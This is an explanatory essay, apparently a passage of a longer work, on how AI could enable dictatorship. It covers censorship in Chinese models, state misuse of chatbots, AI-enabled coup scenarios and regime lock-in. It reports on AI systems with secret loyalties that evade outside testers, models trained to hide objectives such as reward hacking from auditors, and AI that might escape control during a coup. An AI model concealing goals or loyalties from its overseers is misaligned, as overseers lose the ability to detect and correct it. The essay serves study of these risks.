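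Developers can censor a model through a filter around it or through its training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) records that DeepSeek's online service blocks some answers and returns the error message "Content Exists Risk". Anyone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere avoids that filter, but not the effects of training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that DeepSeek's R1 model avoids political topics in several languages, and that this avoidance carries over to smaller models trained to imitate R1.

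Much of this avoidance probably comes from a late stage of training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested 10,030 prompts that R1 censors on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Part of the gap comes from using prompts chosen because R1 refuses them, since almost any other model would refuse fewer. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a company can make a model much more evasive without rebuilding it from scratch.

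Censorship in one country can also influence models made in another. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, links the answers of commercial models to the state-controlled media in their training data. The models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus. This required no order from Beijing, because the companies' models learned Chinese partly from text that the Chinese state had shaped.

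### State employees who use chatbots

AI companies can see some of what officials try to do with their products. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), people apparently connected to Chinese government bodies used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and research critics. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. IT Brew (2025), a technology news site, notes that OpenAI saw people designing such tools but did not see them carry out any monitoring. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another group, probably in China, that produced cartoons attacking American trade policy and asked for help with monitoring systems.

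OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the CCP at home and abroad, using hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. In one operation, staff spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to make people believe that a dissident had died.

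The campaign against Takaichi seems to have achieved very little. OpenAI's investigators found videos with single-digit views, and the most popular meme whose views they could count had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Harassment of individual dissidents may well have done more damage, because it can frighten its target even if no one else sees it.

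These reports have limits as evidence. OpenAI relies largely on what the user typed, and an official writing to superiors has reasons to exaggerate, although the company's investigators matched some of the user's descriptions to real accounts and websites. OpenAI also competes with Chinese developers and promotes its own products as "democratic AI", a phrase it uses in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The case also shows that a refusal by an American model does little to stop officials who can run a capable Chinese model on their own machines.

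### Similar tools under different governments

Most of this evidence comes from China, partly because so many researchers study it. Sania and colleagues compared the IJOP with five systems in other countries, following each from conception through design and testing to daily use. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary with the type of government, but found no clear pattern.

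| System | Country | Purpose | What the researchers report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Police often log vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion, but outside experts have evaluated the vans |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city shut it down after audits |
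| Lavender | Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target, though the army says they verify targets against legal criteria |
| IJOP | China | Policing Xinjiang | It singles out Uyghurs, and the results of its pilot remain secret |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

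Sfera began as a convenience for passengers. Moscow residents who had attended earlier protests have described being arrested before major holidays, when no protest had yet begun. A government can repurpose a database whenever its leaders choose, including in a democracy, so an elected leader trying to avoid removal from office would already have some of the necessary equipment.

But the type of government may still matter. The comparison covered only features that enable abuse in six well-documented systems, leaving features that might prevent it for future work. Some of those possible safeguards appear in the findings anyway. Amsterdam's system was the only one that officials formally dismantled, and they did so after auditors showed it was biased. Independent experts evaluated only the Dutch and British systems. Democracies evidently build tools that a dictator could use, but their citizens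 have a better chance of finding out about them and getting rid of them.

### What frightened officials hide

Some researchers think AI could weaken dictators by misinforming them. Dictators already tend to be badly informed, because people avoid delivering bad news that could cost them their jobs or their freedom. In 1958, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages based on the inflated numbers, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

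Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that machine learning could make this problem worse. A model learns from data, and in an authoritarian country censorship and fear distort the data. Suppose 40% of a city's residents are angry with the government but only 5% dare to say so online. A model that reads their posts will put the angry share at 5%. If the ruler then arrests some of the critics, the share who speak up may fall to 2%, and the model's estimate will fall with it, as if the arrests had made people happier. The next model is trained on these newer posts, which understate the anger even more. In a democracy, elections and a free press would eventually expose the mistake.

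The conditions for such an error exist. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed most discussion of protests and other collective action from the Chinese text that developers train models on. An official who consulted the model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist would learn nothing about why people had supported him. But there is no documented case of a ruler making a serious mistake because of AI.

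The argument also applies much more to some uses of AI than to others. People can hide their opinions more easily than their faces, so facial recognition can work well even where people are afraid to say what they think. Even PRIO, which rejects the idea that AI is a "silver bullet" for autocrats, grants that some surveillance tools are "functioning exactly as intended" and have made it harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Mao could have checked the harvest with satellite images and software to analyse them. A ruler could also keep an uncensored model for private use, or have AI read people's messages to their friends, which are usually franker than their public posts.

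If AI helps police break up opposition but also gives a dictator a false picture of the economy or of a neighbour's army, he could govern worse and still stay in office. His subjects would then suffer from both the repression and the bad decisions.

### From narrow tools to superintelligence

The figures in *AI-tocracy* imply that four standard deviations of additional facial recognition would completely cancel the effect of protest-friendly weather, but only if the paper's straight line, plotted up to two standard deviations above the average, continues that far. More importantly, a superintelligence could plan operations, write software and supervise other machines as well as recognize faces, and studies of cameras can't be used to estimate how many officers that would replace.

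The existing evidence is more informative about motive. Governments buy surveillance tools when they feel threatened, and some use them against peaceful opponents. The same governments would probably be interested in something far more powerful. Sania and colleagues add that none of this harm requires highly capable AI, so people have reason to restrict these tools whether or not superintelligence arrives.

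The evidence doesn't settle whether AI can free a ruler from needing other people. Every system described here depends on people, such as the officers who make arrests, the neighbours who watch each other in Xinjiang, and the hundreds of staff who run fake accounts. A sceptic can conclude that AI makes loyal employees more productive but doesn't replace them, while someone more worried can reply that more capable AI might do the work these people do now because today's tools can't.

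Extrapolating from today's AI is just as uncertain for the information problem. A superintelligence might work out what people really think from a few clues. But a ruler who punishes honest advisers might also insist on an AI that flatters him, and Chinese developers already train their models to avoid unwelcome subjects.

Police staffing is probably the best thing to watch. The first premise becomes more plausible if forces that adopt AI shrink without losing control, while the sceptic's view gains support if they keep the same number of people and watch more of the population. The drop in police hiring after purchases of facial recognition is some evidence for the first premise, but it dates from the 2010s, and the departments that hired fewer officers still needed the ones they had.

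## How one person or a small group could gain control

The second premise is that someone could obtain this kind of control. AI that can replace soldiers and officials puts someone in power only if it obeys them and nobody with comparable AI stops them first. Four kinds of people are well placed to try: an autocrat already in office, an elected leader who refuses to leave, the head of an AI company, and officers who command automated forces.

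The most detailed account of how one person or a small group could gain control is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that this is far beyond the AI of 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders consider it plausible within five or ten years.

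### What makes a coup easier

An office-holder could acquire an AI workforce that obeys them personally, even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. As commander-in-chief, the head of state insists that the robots follow his orders. Their developers train them to obey both him and the law, but never settle which takes priority when they conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders, and a head of state with good AI advisers could work out which ones.

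A secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve the army or ministry that uses it while serving someone else. Forethought considers senior executives of AI companies the people most likely to want one. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work, and the people doing it might have noticed or talked. If AI did the engineering, an executive might need no human accomplices. Systems loyal to the executive could help build the next generation with the same loyalty, and each generation could do the same for the next until one ran an army's robots.

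Exclusive access would let a few people use AI systems far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Since software can work around the clock, the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends on AI reaching that efficiency, but even a thousandth of that workforce would give one person the equivalent of at least five million staff. A chief executive could cite productivity to demand unmonitored access to these systems, and a president could cite national security.

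One of the report's scenarios combines all of this. In 2030 the U.S. government brings frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, under a scientist named Nathan Reeves. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with his work, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all later systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty because no other organisation has AI as capable, and the armed forces adopt the systems. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House and he declares himself head of state.

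Reeves succeeds only because everything that might have stopped him fails. He faces no rival companies, no staff who could leak the plan, no competent testers and no cautious generals. These failures have common causes, which makes them more likely to happen together. Creating a single project removed the rivals and left the testers with weaker AI, and replacing the researchers removed the potential whistleblowers.

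### Why a small lead could grow

Reeves owed his advantage to a government order, but a private company could also pull ahead if AI took over AI research. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and a fully automated laboratory makes progress ten times as fast as one with human researchers. A automates first, and in the three months before B does the same, A makes as much progress as human researchers would make in 30 months. B then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but that lag now equals 30 months of progress at the old pace. If the automated laboratory also got faster as its AI improved, the gap would be even wider.

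Forethought points out that a leading company could protect its position by buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hamper its competitors, or even sabotaging those competitors. It might also withhold its best models because releasing them would be dangerous, and outsiders then wouldn't know how far behind they were. Training costs also keep rising. Forethought's report cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford.

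How much a small lead matters depends mostly on how much automation speeds up research. If automation only doubled the pace, A's three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the old pace. Ten times as many AI researchers won't make ten times the progress if they all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

So far no company has pulled far ahead of its rivals in AI. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, but eleven months later Anthropic still has close rivals. Programming is only part of research, though, so a company could still take a sudden lead once AI can do the rest.

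Close rivals might not keep each other in check. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that people maintain a balance of power partly because each person can be in only one place at a time, has to rely on others, and eventually dies. These limits don't apply to an AI system that its owner can copy a million times.

### Can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

A commercial AI model has already shown something like a crude loyalty. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own views before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the company's position, and changed the model's instructions. Users caught this quickly because Grok displayed its searches. If someone had tried to hide the loyalty, it would have been harder to find.

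In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, then asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. The objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in training, so the experiment did not involve loyalty to a person.

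*AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to a country, that the models don't disclose when asked. An AI investigator uncovered some of these behaviours, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Some tools that revealed a lot when tested on their own did little to help the investigator identify the behaviours.

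Auditors can therefore find some hidden loyalties, at least when they have full access and know there is something to look for. A company head with something to hide could refuse that access unless a law or contract required it. Forethought also worries that auditors might have much weaker AI than the company. Experiments on today's models can't show how well such auditors would do, because that depends on whether detection improves as fast as concealment.

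### Whom Dario Amodei fears most

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranks the groups that might use powerful AI to seize power or keep it. He puts the CCP first because China has the second-best AI in the world, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI needs so few people to operate it that a leader might get around those safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres but don't develop frontier models come third, and AI companies come fourth.

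Axios quotes Amodei as saying it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include AI companies among those who might seize power. He includes them because they control large data centres, train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He considers them a smaller risk than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

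Thezvi finds it "curious" that companies come only fourth in Amodei's list. The order does suit Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Donald Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had earlier accused Anthropic of self-interest, saying it spread fear to influence regulation. The article also mentions the company's contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million. But Amodei didn't have to name his own industry at all, and his order is reasonable as a ranking of who already has coercive power, since autocrats control police and armies and company heads don't, even though autocrats may not have the best AI.

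### An autocrat who builds or steals frontier AI

An autocrat doesn't need to overthrow anyone, and can order companies and officials to cooperate. The autocrat's main obstacle is foreign competition. China is the only authoritarian country whose companies are near the frontier of AI, and if automated research turned small leads into large ones, even China could effectively be years behind.

That would make theft more attractive. In July 2017 Musk forwarded his OpenAI co-founders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed, according to emails OpenAI published, and sketched a path for the lab that ended in a "Government project", with question marks for the date. But a stolen model soon goes out of date, and the thief needs enough chips to run it at scale. A ruler who seized a foreign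 company's data centre would have the chips but would still have trouble developing the next model.

A leader who obtained superintelligent AI might still have to share control of it. In China, Xi Jinping's senior party colleagues would have good reason to block a system that obeyed only him. But they might not get the chance if engineers introduced it gradually as a security measure, with no independent court or newspaper to tell them what it did. Once frontier AI is in the country, an autocrat probably faces fewer obstacles at home than an elected leader, a company head or a group of officers.

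### An elected leader who stages a self-coup

Leaders who came to office lawfully have sometimes seized power the law didn't give them, and whether they kept it has usually depended on how the army responded. In April 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution. The army backed him, and he governed until 2000.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, and that he did not carry out the order. The 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. Robot troops that obeyed the president might have removed the legislators before they could vote.

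Courts are an elected leader's most obvious obstacle, but a ruling like the one that protected Anthropic in August 2026 works only if officials obey it or someone else forces them to. Courts are also better at stopping one flagrant act than thousands of small ones. Forethought notes that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could search every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign accounts for violations while ignoring those of supporters. Each prosecution might be lawful. The same president could also replace an electoral commission's staff with AI in the name of efficiency.

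AI that refused unlawful orders could do what the South Korean commander did. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei fears that a fully automated drone army would obey orders that professionally trained soldiers would object to, and suggests giving courts access to an off switch. But it's hard to specify when a system should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the judges may all claim the law is on their side, and a president with AI lawyers could produce a plausible justification for every order. Refusals also give power to whoever decides when the AI should refuse. A company that can make an army's robots reject illegal orders might be able to make them reject legal ones, and governments know this. Hegseth's demands of Anthropic were part of a dispute over who decides what a model will do.

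An elected leader also has limited time. An American president has four years, or eight at most, to automate enough of the army and civil service to take control before losing an election or reaching the term limit. A president who took office just as the technology matured would be far more dangerous than one with the same ambitions who took office ten years earlier.

### The head of an AI company

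OpenAI's founders saw this danger in each other and in their competitors before anyone had built such AI. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. A year later Sutskever and Brockman had the same fear about Musk and sent him their email about an "AGI dictatorship".

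Musk had told the two men that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". They also wrote that they couldn't fully trust the judgement of the fourth founder, Sam Altman, and asked him how AGI fitted into his political goals. They admitted that they had nearly dropped the question of control, partly because they had been thinking about the value of their own shares.

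Altman testified in May 2026 as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so he had an obvious interest in making Musk look dangerous. He said the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He recalled that when they asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said that Musk wouldn't sign a contract limiting his control to the early days.

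The usual checks on a company head have not worked very well at OpenAI. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and former directors later told a court that one reason was his resistance to their oversight. He returned five days later because employees had protested. The staff's support for him outweighed the board's legal authority. If AI did the staff's work, a chief executive could ignore both the board and the employees.

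Musk's lawsuit didn't settle how far a non-profit may restructure after making promises to donors and the public either. Jurors unanimously decided that he had sued too late, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports. Musk vowed to appeal. No leak revealed the founders' warning about a dictatorship, which stayed private for seven years until litigation brought it out.

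The state is a much bigger obstacle, because it has an army and can arrest people. Companies have occasionally grown powerful enough to behave like states. Amodei gives the example of the East India Company, which had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament tightened its control over the company in stages. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, after a rebellion that began when its Indian soldiers mutinied, which robot soldiers might not have done.

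In another Forethought scenario, a company automates itself, fills its factories with general-purpose robots and has them build an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. This would work only if the government had let the company build an enormous industrial base. Factories need land, power and suppliers, so they are much harder to hide than software. Rival companies would also have strong reasons to raise the alarm. As long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, none of their heads could do this alone. A company head might find it easier to help a friendly president stage a self-coup and then keep the president dependent on the company.

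### Officers who seize automated forces

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the rest of the army did not intervene. Even attempts have been rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to as well.

Automated forces have no such expectations. Officers could take control of them by exploiting a badly designed chain of command or by hacking them. Forethought warns that systems designed by the same AI may share weaknesses.

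AI could help officers stage a coup even if all their troops are human. The report describes a scenario in which most people in a military consult the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it and instruct it to tell everyone at once that a coup is under way and has broad support. If Naunihal Singh is right that troops in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side, the message could persuade them to join and so create the support it described.

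Armies buy new equipment slowly, which may be the best protection against a takeover by a small group. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. At that pace, an army would take decades to replace its soldiers with machines, leaving plenty of time to find flaws in the chain of command. Armies get new equipment faster in war. Ukraine built well over a million drones in 2024 with an industry that had barely existed when Russia invaded two years earlier, although human pilots still flew most of them. Forethought expects the threat of war to have the same effect, since a government that fears defeat will take risks with its command structure that it would otherwise reject.

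A partly automated military might be enough to take a capital but not to hold a country, because human soldiers elsewhere could march on the city if they knew what had happened and trusted their own equipment. Officers who controlled one supplier's drones would also have a problem if the air force used drones from another supplier.

### Replies to the coups report

When the report appeared, some online commenters worried about how politicians would use its warning. A president who fears a coup by an AI company could put loyal allies in charge of it, which would make a self-coup easier, or could speed up the race with China. Others replied that this would be a bad bet even for a selfish leader, because allies can turn on each other and only one person or a small group can end up in charge, so almost everyone who joins such a contest will lose.

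Another complaint was that the report deals mainly with coups inside one country. If the American government controlled superintelligence and no coup took place, Americans could still vote it out, but the other 95% or so of humanity would have no say. Davidson and his colleagues partly address this concern by warning that a successful coup in the leading country could let its leaders dominate the rest of the world.

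The most awkward objection is that a coup could be less bad than risking loss of control of AI. Suppose AI systems that escaped human control would destroy everything of value in the future, and a human dictator would destroy a tenth of it. A coup that removed the risk of loss of control would then be the lesser evil if that risk was above 10%, and many people who study AI think it is.

The calculation assumes that the coup would remove the risk. But someone staging an AI-enabled coup has to trust AI systems with an army, and few people would be available to supervise those systems because most would oppose the plan. If the systems were secretly pursuing goals of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves. If they handed power to the new ruler, they were probably controllable anyway, and the coup would have prevented much less harm than calculated.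 Unless the ruler's country was far ahead, its rivals would also still be racing to build their own systems.

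## Whether an AI-backed dictatorship could last indefinitely

The third premise is that an AI-backed dictatorship could last. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it fell after twelve years. If dictators with superintelligent AI fell as quickly, the world would suffer badly and then have a chance to recover. Much of the special concern about such dictators therefore depends on whether AI could keep a regime in power far longer than modern dictatorships have lasted.

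### Three strengths of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, becomes extremely hard to reverse. In its weakest form, a regime outlasts its ruler, as North Korea's has done twice. In a stronger form, it outlasts every rival that exists today, at home or abroad. In the strongest, it lasts as long as civilisation does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) places a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove among existential risks, alongside human extinction.

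The weakest form of lasting dictatorship, in which autocracy continues under new rulers, is common. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. After the Shah fled Iran in 1979, for example, the clergy set up a new autocracy. AI could make that outcome more likely, since a rebel who captured a working system of automated control would have little selfish reason to dismantle it.

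### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is about 0.69/*p* years when *p* is small.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | practically zero |
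| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

The first row is close to the historical record. The 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues studied lasted a combined 4,587 years, so at most about 6% collapsed in an average year. The figure depends on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count smaller changes in the rules as the end of a regime, so they find that regimes end much more often.

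The risk also varies widely between regimes. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and a regime with a 5% yearly risk of losing power would have only a 2% chance of lasting that long. A few out of 280 regimes might last that long by luck, but the Kims' yearly risk has probably been well below average.

A regime's yearly risks of falling from different causes roughly add up, so removing most of them may not be enough for it to last indefinitely. Suppose the total risk is 5% a year, with coups accounting for two percentage points and revolts, foreign wars and everything else for one point each. AI that eliminated coups and revolts would still leave a risk of 2% a year and a half-life of 34 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need to keep the total below one in a million per year.

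A regime would not have to make itself permanent all at once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. Whether this works forever depends on how fast the risk falls. If the regime has a 10% chance of collapsing in the first period, and that chance halves with each new period, it has about an 81% chance of never collapsing. If every period carries the same 10% risk, the regime will eventually fall, although it still has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years.

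### What has ended dictatorships

A ruler's death rarely brings down a regime, though it seems the most obvious limit on how long one can last. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the dictator left another way. A researcher told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023) that even where one person had dominated the state, the regime survived about 80% of the time.

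The economist Bryan Caplan nevertheless considers succession the weak point of totalitarian regimes, which try to remake their subjects as well as rule them. He makes the case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The Soviet Communist Party survived Stalin's death, but his successor Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping kept China's party in power after Mao while largely abandoning his policies. Both cases would count as continuity in a tally of surviving regimes, although life changed for millions of people.

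AI might remove this limit by speeding up medical research until rulers no longer aged. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an estimate that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because something else usually removes them. But curing ageing would matter far more if AI had already dealt with the other dangers, since ageing would then be the main one left.

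Obedient machines would reduce the danger of coups more than any other danger, but eliminating coups would protect rulers more than regimes. Coups toppled two of the three leaders of Argentina's 1966 to 1973 military dictatorship, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, but the officers kept governing.

A popular revolt would have little chance against an army of reliable robots, and a rich enough regime could stop one from forming. *AGI and Lock-in* considers giving every person a full-time AI watcher as capable as a human. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year per person, which no country could afford. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost per person would fall to between $292 and $14,600 within ten years. MacAskill expects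 that if most future minds are AI systems, a dictator could have them designed to support the regime and would not need to watch them.

Defeat in war ended Nazi Germany, and Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life. AI can't remove the danger of defeat for a regime whose enemies have AI too. It could prevent some blunders, such as Hitler's decision to declare war on the United States, but only if the ruler took its advice. Rulers don't always heed warnings, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

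The evidence on whether economic failure brings down regimes is mixed. Using data on more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, Djuve and colleagues find that poverty and weak growth make a regime more likely to break down, and that poverty predicts popular uprisings particularly strongly. Caplan's account suggests that the worst regimes are exceptions. Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Both can be right, because extreme terror can hold down a population that would overthrow a milder government.

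An automated economy could make a regime rich enough to avoid the problem. Veitch expects the opposite, because competition over AI exposes authoritarian states to the booms and busts of the world economy while automation leaves more and more of their citizens unneeded and disaffected. These pressures could well topple a government that is only halfway through automating, but they are less of a threat to one that has finished, if its machines can both run the economy and keep order.

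The last danger is reform from inside, which Caplan blames for the Soviet collapse. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985 because his colleagues hadn't insisted on a hard-liner, and his moderate reforms got out of hand. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would have saved the system, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year already kept people afraid. The regime needed to detect the sceptics in its own leadership. Caplan imagined future governments might do this with brain scans or genetic tests, but software that reads officials' messages could do it much sooner, though more crudely.

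An AI that enforced the founder's rules could stop a future reformer like Gorbachev from changing them, but only if it could overrule whoever was in charge. A dictator who wanted permanent rules would have to give the AI that power, perhaps even over himself. If he kept the power to change the rules, he might pass it to an heir, who could use it to liberalise.

### How AI could carry out fixed goals for millions of years

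In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his colleagues give the most thorough argument that an AI-backed dictatorship could last. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, which is less than superintelligence. They argue that an institution with such AI could preserve its goals, keep acting on them and defend itself.

Preserving the founders' goals is the easiest part. With a written constitution, later generations have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An institution with advanced AI could instead store an artificial mind that had spent years learning exactly what the founders wanted. Computers can keep many copies of a file and correct any copy that differs from the rest, so the chance of a lasting error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If the copies are on several continents, no local fire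 or earthquake can destroy them all.

The institution must also keep acting on the stored goals, which is harder, because AI systems have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest regularly resetting the systems to an earlier, tested state, and having less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned more. When a new kind of question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of interpreting their constitution. A very cautious institution could ban new technology and philosophy so that new questions rarely came up.

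Finally, the institution has to survive. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes at this stage that it already has more military and economic power than everyone else combined, so it can build as many loyal systems as it needs and prevent anyone from building a rival force. Natural disasters would then be a minor threat. The paper cites an estimate that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. That is about one in a million per year, or a half-life of roughly 690,000 years, and machines that need neither food nor sunlight should last longer.

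Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently powerful institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. They are most confident that such an institution could store its goals and defend itself. They are less sure that AI can be made to keep the intended goals, and they admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

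### Drift, shared errors and quarrels

Finnveden and his colleagues propose, among other measures against drift, letting several AI systems vote. Suppose five systems each have a 1% chance of misjudging a question. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is about one in 100,000. But if all five are copies with the same flaw, they will be wrong together, and the chance is still one in 100. Finnveden and his colleagues recognise that voting works only against drift that is effectively random, and they rely on testing to catch the rest. Their main uncertainty about whether an enemy could destroy such an institution is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do far more damage where power is so centralised.

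They also argue that a ruler would need to solve only an easy version of the alignment problem. The AI would not have to be superhuman or compete with less carefully built systems, because the ruler could forbid such systems and spend decades checking every part of the AI. That is plausible for a ruler who already dominates the world, but a dictator with rivals has to keep up with them and might have to deploy AI before anyone knows whether it will stay loyal.

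A dictator's inner circle can split even if the AI works perfectly. If five people share control of it, any of them might try to exclude the other four. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have avoided this problem by filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself, and suggests that such a regime might last indefinitely without outside interference. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of the same person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin might also distrust one another, since he had many of his closest colleagues shot.

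History also gives reason for doubt. Djuve and colleagues write that "all political regimes eventually die", and people have expected permanent tyranny before. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that nothing in the century's history suggested that radical totalitarian regimes would transform themselves. Ten years later, communist governments were falling across eastern Europe.

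All of those regimes depended on people, however, so their fall doesn't show what would happen to one that didn't. And only one attempt at a permanent regime would have to succeed, however many had failed before it. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that somebody would establish one, there would be about a 50% chance of it happening within 690 years.

### One country or the whole world

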